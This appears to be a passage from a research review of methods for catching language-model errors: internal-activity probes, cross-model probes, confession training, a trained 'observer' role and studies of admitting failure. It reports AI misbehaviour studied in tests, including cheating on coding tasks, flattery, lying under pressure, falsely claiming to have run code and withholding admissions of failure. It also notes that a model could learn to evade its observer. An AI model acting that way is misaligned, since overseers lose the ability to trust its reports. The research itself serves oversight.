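The first two rows measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict is often wrong. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would still miss 68% of the errors. By the earlier calculation for review, keeping only the answers that Gemma endorsed would reduce its error rate from 24.5% to about 18%.

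A stricter cutoff could work better, because Gemma was strongly biased towards answering yes. If its evaluations follow bell curves, as the researchers' measure of discrimination assumes, a neutral cutoff would reject about 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. About 8% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The method would be quite useful for trivia, though the remaining errors would mostly be answers the model rated as likely to be right.

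The second attempt raised accuracy only to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect and 27% of those it had judged correct, but only about a third of the changes produced a right answer. In the rest, the model detected a possible error but could not correct it.

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers from the researchers, and 5.08 on unrelated ones. The probe predicted successful corrections much better for supplied answers, with an AUROC above 0.81. A developer who tested self-checking only on supplied errors would greatly overestimate how well it works on the model's own errors.

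### Probes on two models

If one model's internal activity reveals only some of its errors, a second model's activity might reveal others. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models by replacing the models' text verdicts with verdicts from probes of their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, after adjusting for how often each method accepted claims overall.

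That gain is useful, but it came from greater accuracy rather than less correlated errors. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 with these probes and 0.25 with text, a difference that could be due to chance. With another type of probe, the share fell from 14.5% to 8.8% while the correlation rose by 0.12. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but did not train the text verdicts. Probes halved the share of false claims that both models accepted on questions about popular misconceptions, but made no difference on a set of simple factual statements.

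Probes can also make shared errors harder to expose with a consistency check, which catches only models that accept both a claim and its opposite. These probes more often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent, so the check missed these errors. This happened partly because the researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data but only about 0.65 on new datasets. It did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests on new data. Labelled examples for a narrowly superhuman system will mostly come from tasks that people can already judge, so a detector would also have to work on unfamiliar data.

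A second model is most likely to help when it has knowledge the first lacks. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that existing detectors do poorly on errors that a model repeats every time, and that adding a probe on another model improved detection. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But people could answer these questions. If one system is far better than all others at a task, a second model's activity may add little.

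### Training models to report their own faults

Developers can also train a model to disclose what it has done. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on confessions, in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task, so admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the main answer. The method rarely missed misbehaviour. In related work by Li and colleagues, models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives that researchers had given them.

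A test of self-reports about misbehaviour mostly measures whether a model will report something it can identify. A model that cheats on a coding task has a record of the cheating, but a model that makes a subtle error in a proof may have no information that the proof is wrong. Training it to confess such errors is also difficult, because the grader needs to know whether the proof was wrong. If the grader misses the error, a report that the proof is sound will look honest.

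*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) rewards accuracy about the model's behaviour instead of admissions. The researchers added a second role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, and answers questions about it. Training had two stages:

1. The observer learned from example questions and answers about what the assistant would do, or why it had responded in a certain way. In some cases, for instance, the assistant had a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate.
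2. Through reinforcement learning, the observer learned to predict how the assistant would behave if someone edited the prompt. It earned more the closer its stated probability was to how often the assistant actually behaved that way. It also answered multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next response.

The researchers then tested the observer on behaviour outside its training data. The scores are averages over five tests, and every method answered without written reasoning.

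| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant directly | 0.776 |

Sharing weights seems to matter, since two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming, and the score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. But when the methods could reason before answering, the observer only matched an outside model reading the transcript. One of the tests also had just 40 examples.

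The tests covered flattery of the user's views, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims such as having run code, and answers influenced by the model's values. None measured whether the observer could identify an honest mistake, and the observer's training does little to teach this skill. If the assistant would always answer 3.25 when dividing 1,150 by 400, the observer earns full reward for predicting 3.25, whether or not anything inside the assistant indicates that the answer is wrong. The researchers also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

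*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) did test honest failures. The main task was to combine four numbers to reach a target, such as using 2, 3, 5 and 7 to make 41 (5 × 7 + 2 × 3). Checking an attempt takes only simple arithmetic, so these errors are much easier to recognise than subtle ones. Most of the models first learned from examples to admit failure, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

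Twenty runs of the same procedure on Qwen2.5-1.5B produced models that solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even tiny differences in rounding during training could shift that share from 19% to 85%. An overseer could therefore get very different amounts of warning from two models with almost the same accuracy.

A model's failure to admit an error was also poor evidence that it had not recognised the error. Inserting the paragraph break that came before admissions in the training examples made admissions more common and more consistent across runs. Adding a message that the attempt had failed did not improve consistency further. Feng and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish failing to recognise an error from recognising it without admitting it.

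Penalising models during training for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts made their rates of admitting failure much more consistent, but the small models solved fewer problems. The penalty only preserves a model's existing tendency to admit failure, so it would not help a model report errors it had never been able to recognise.
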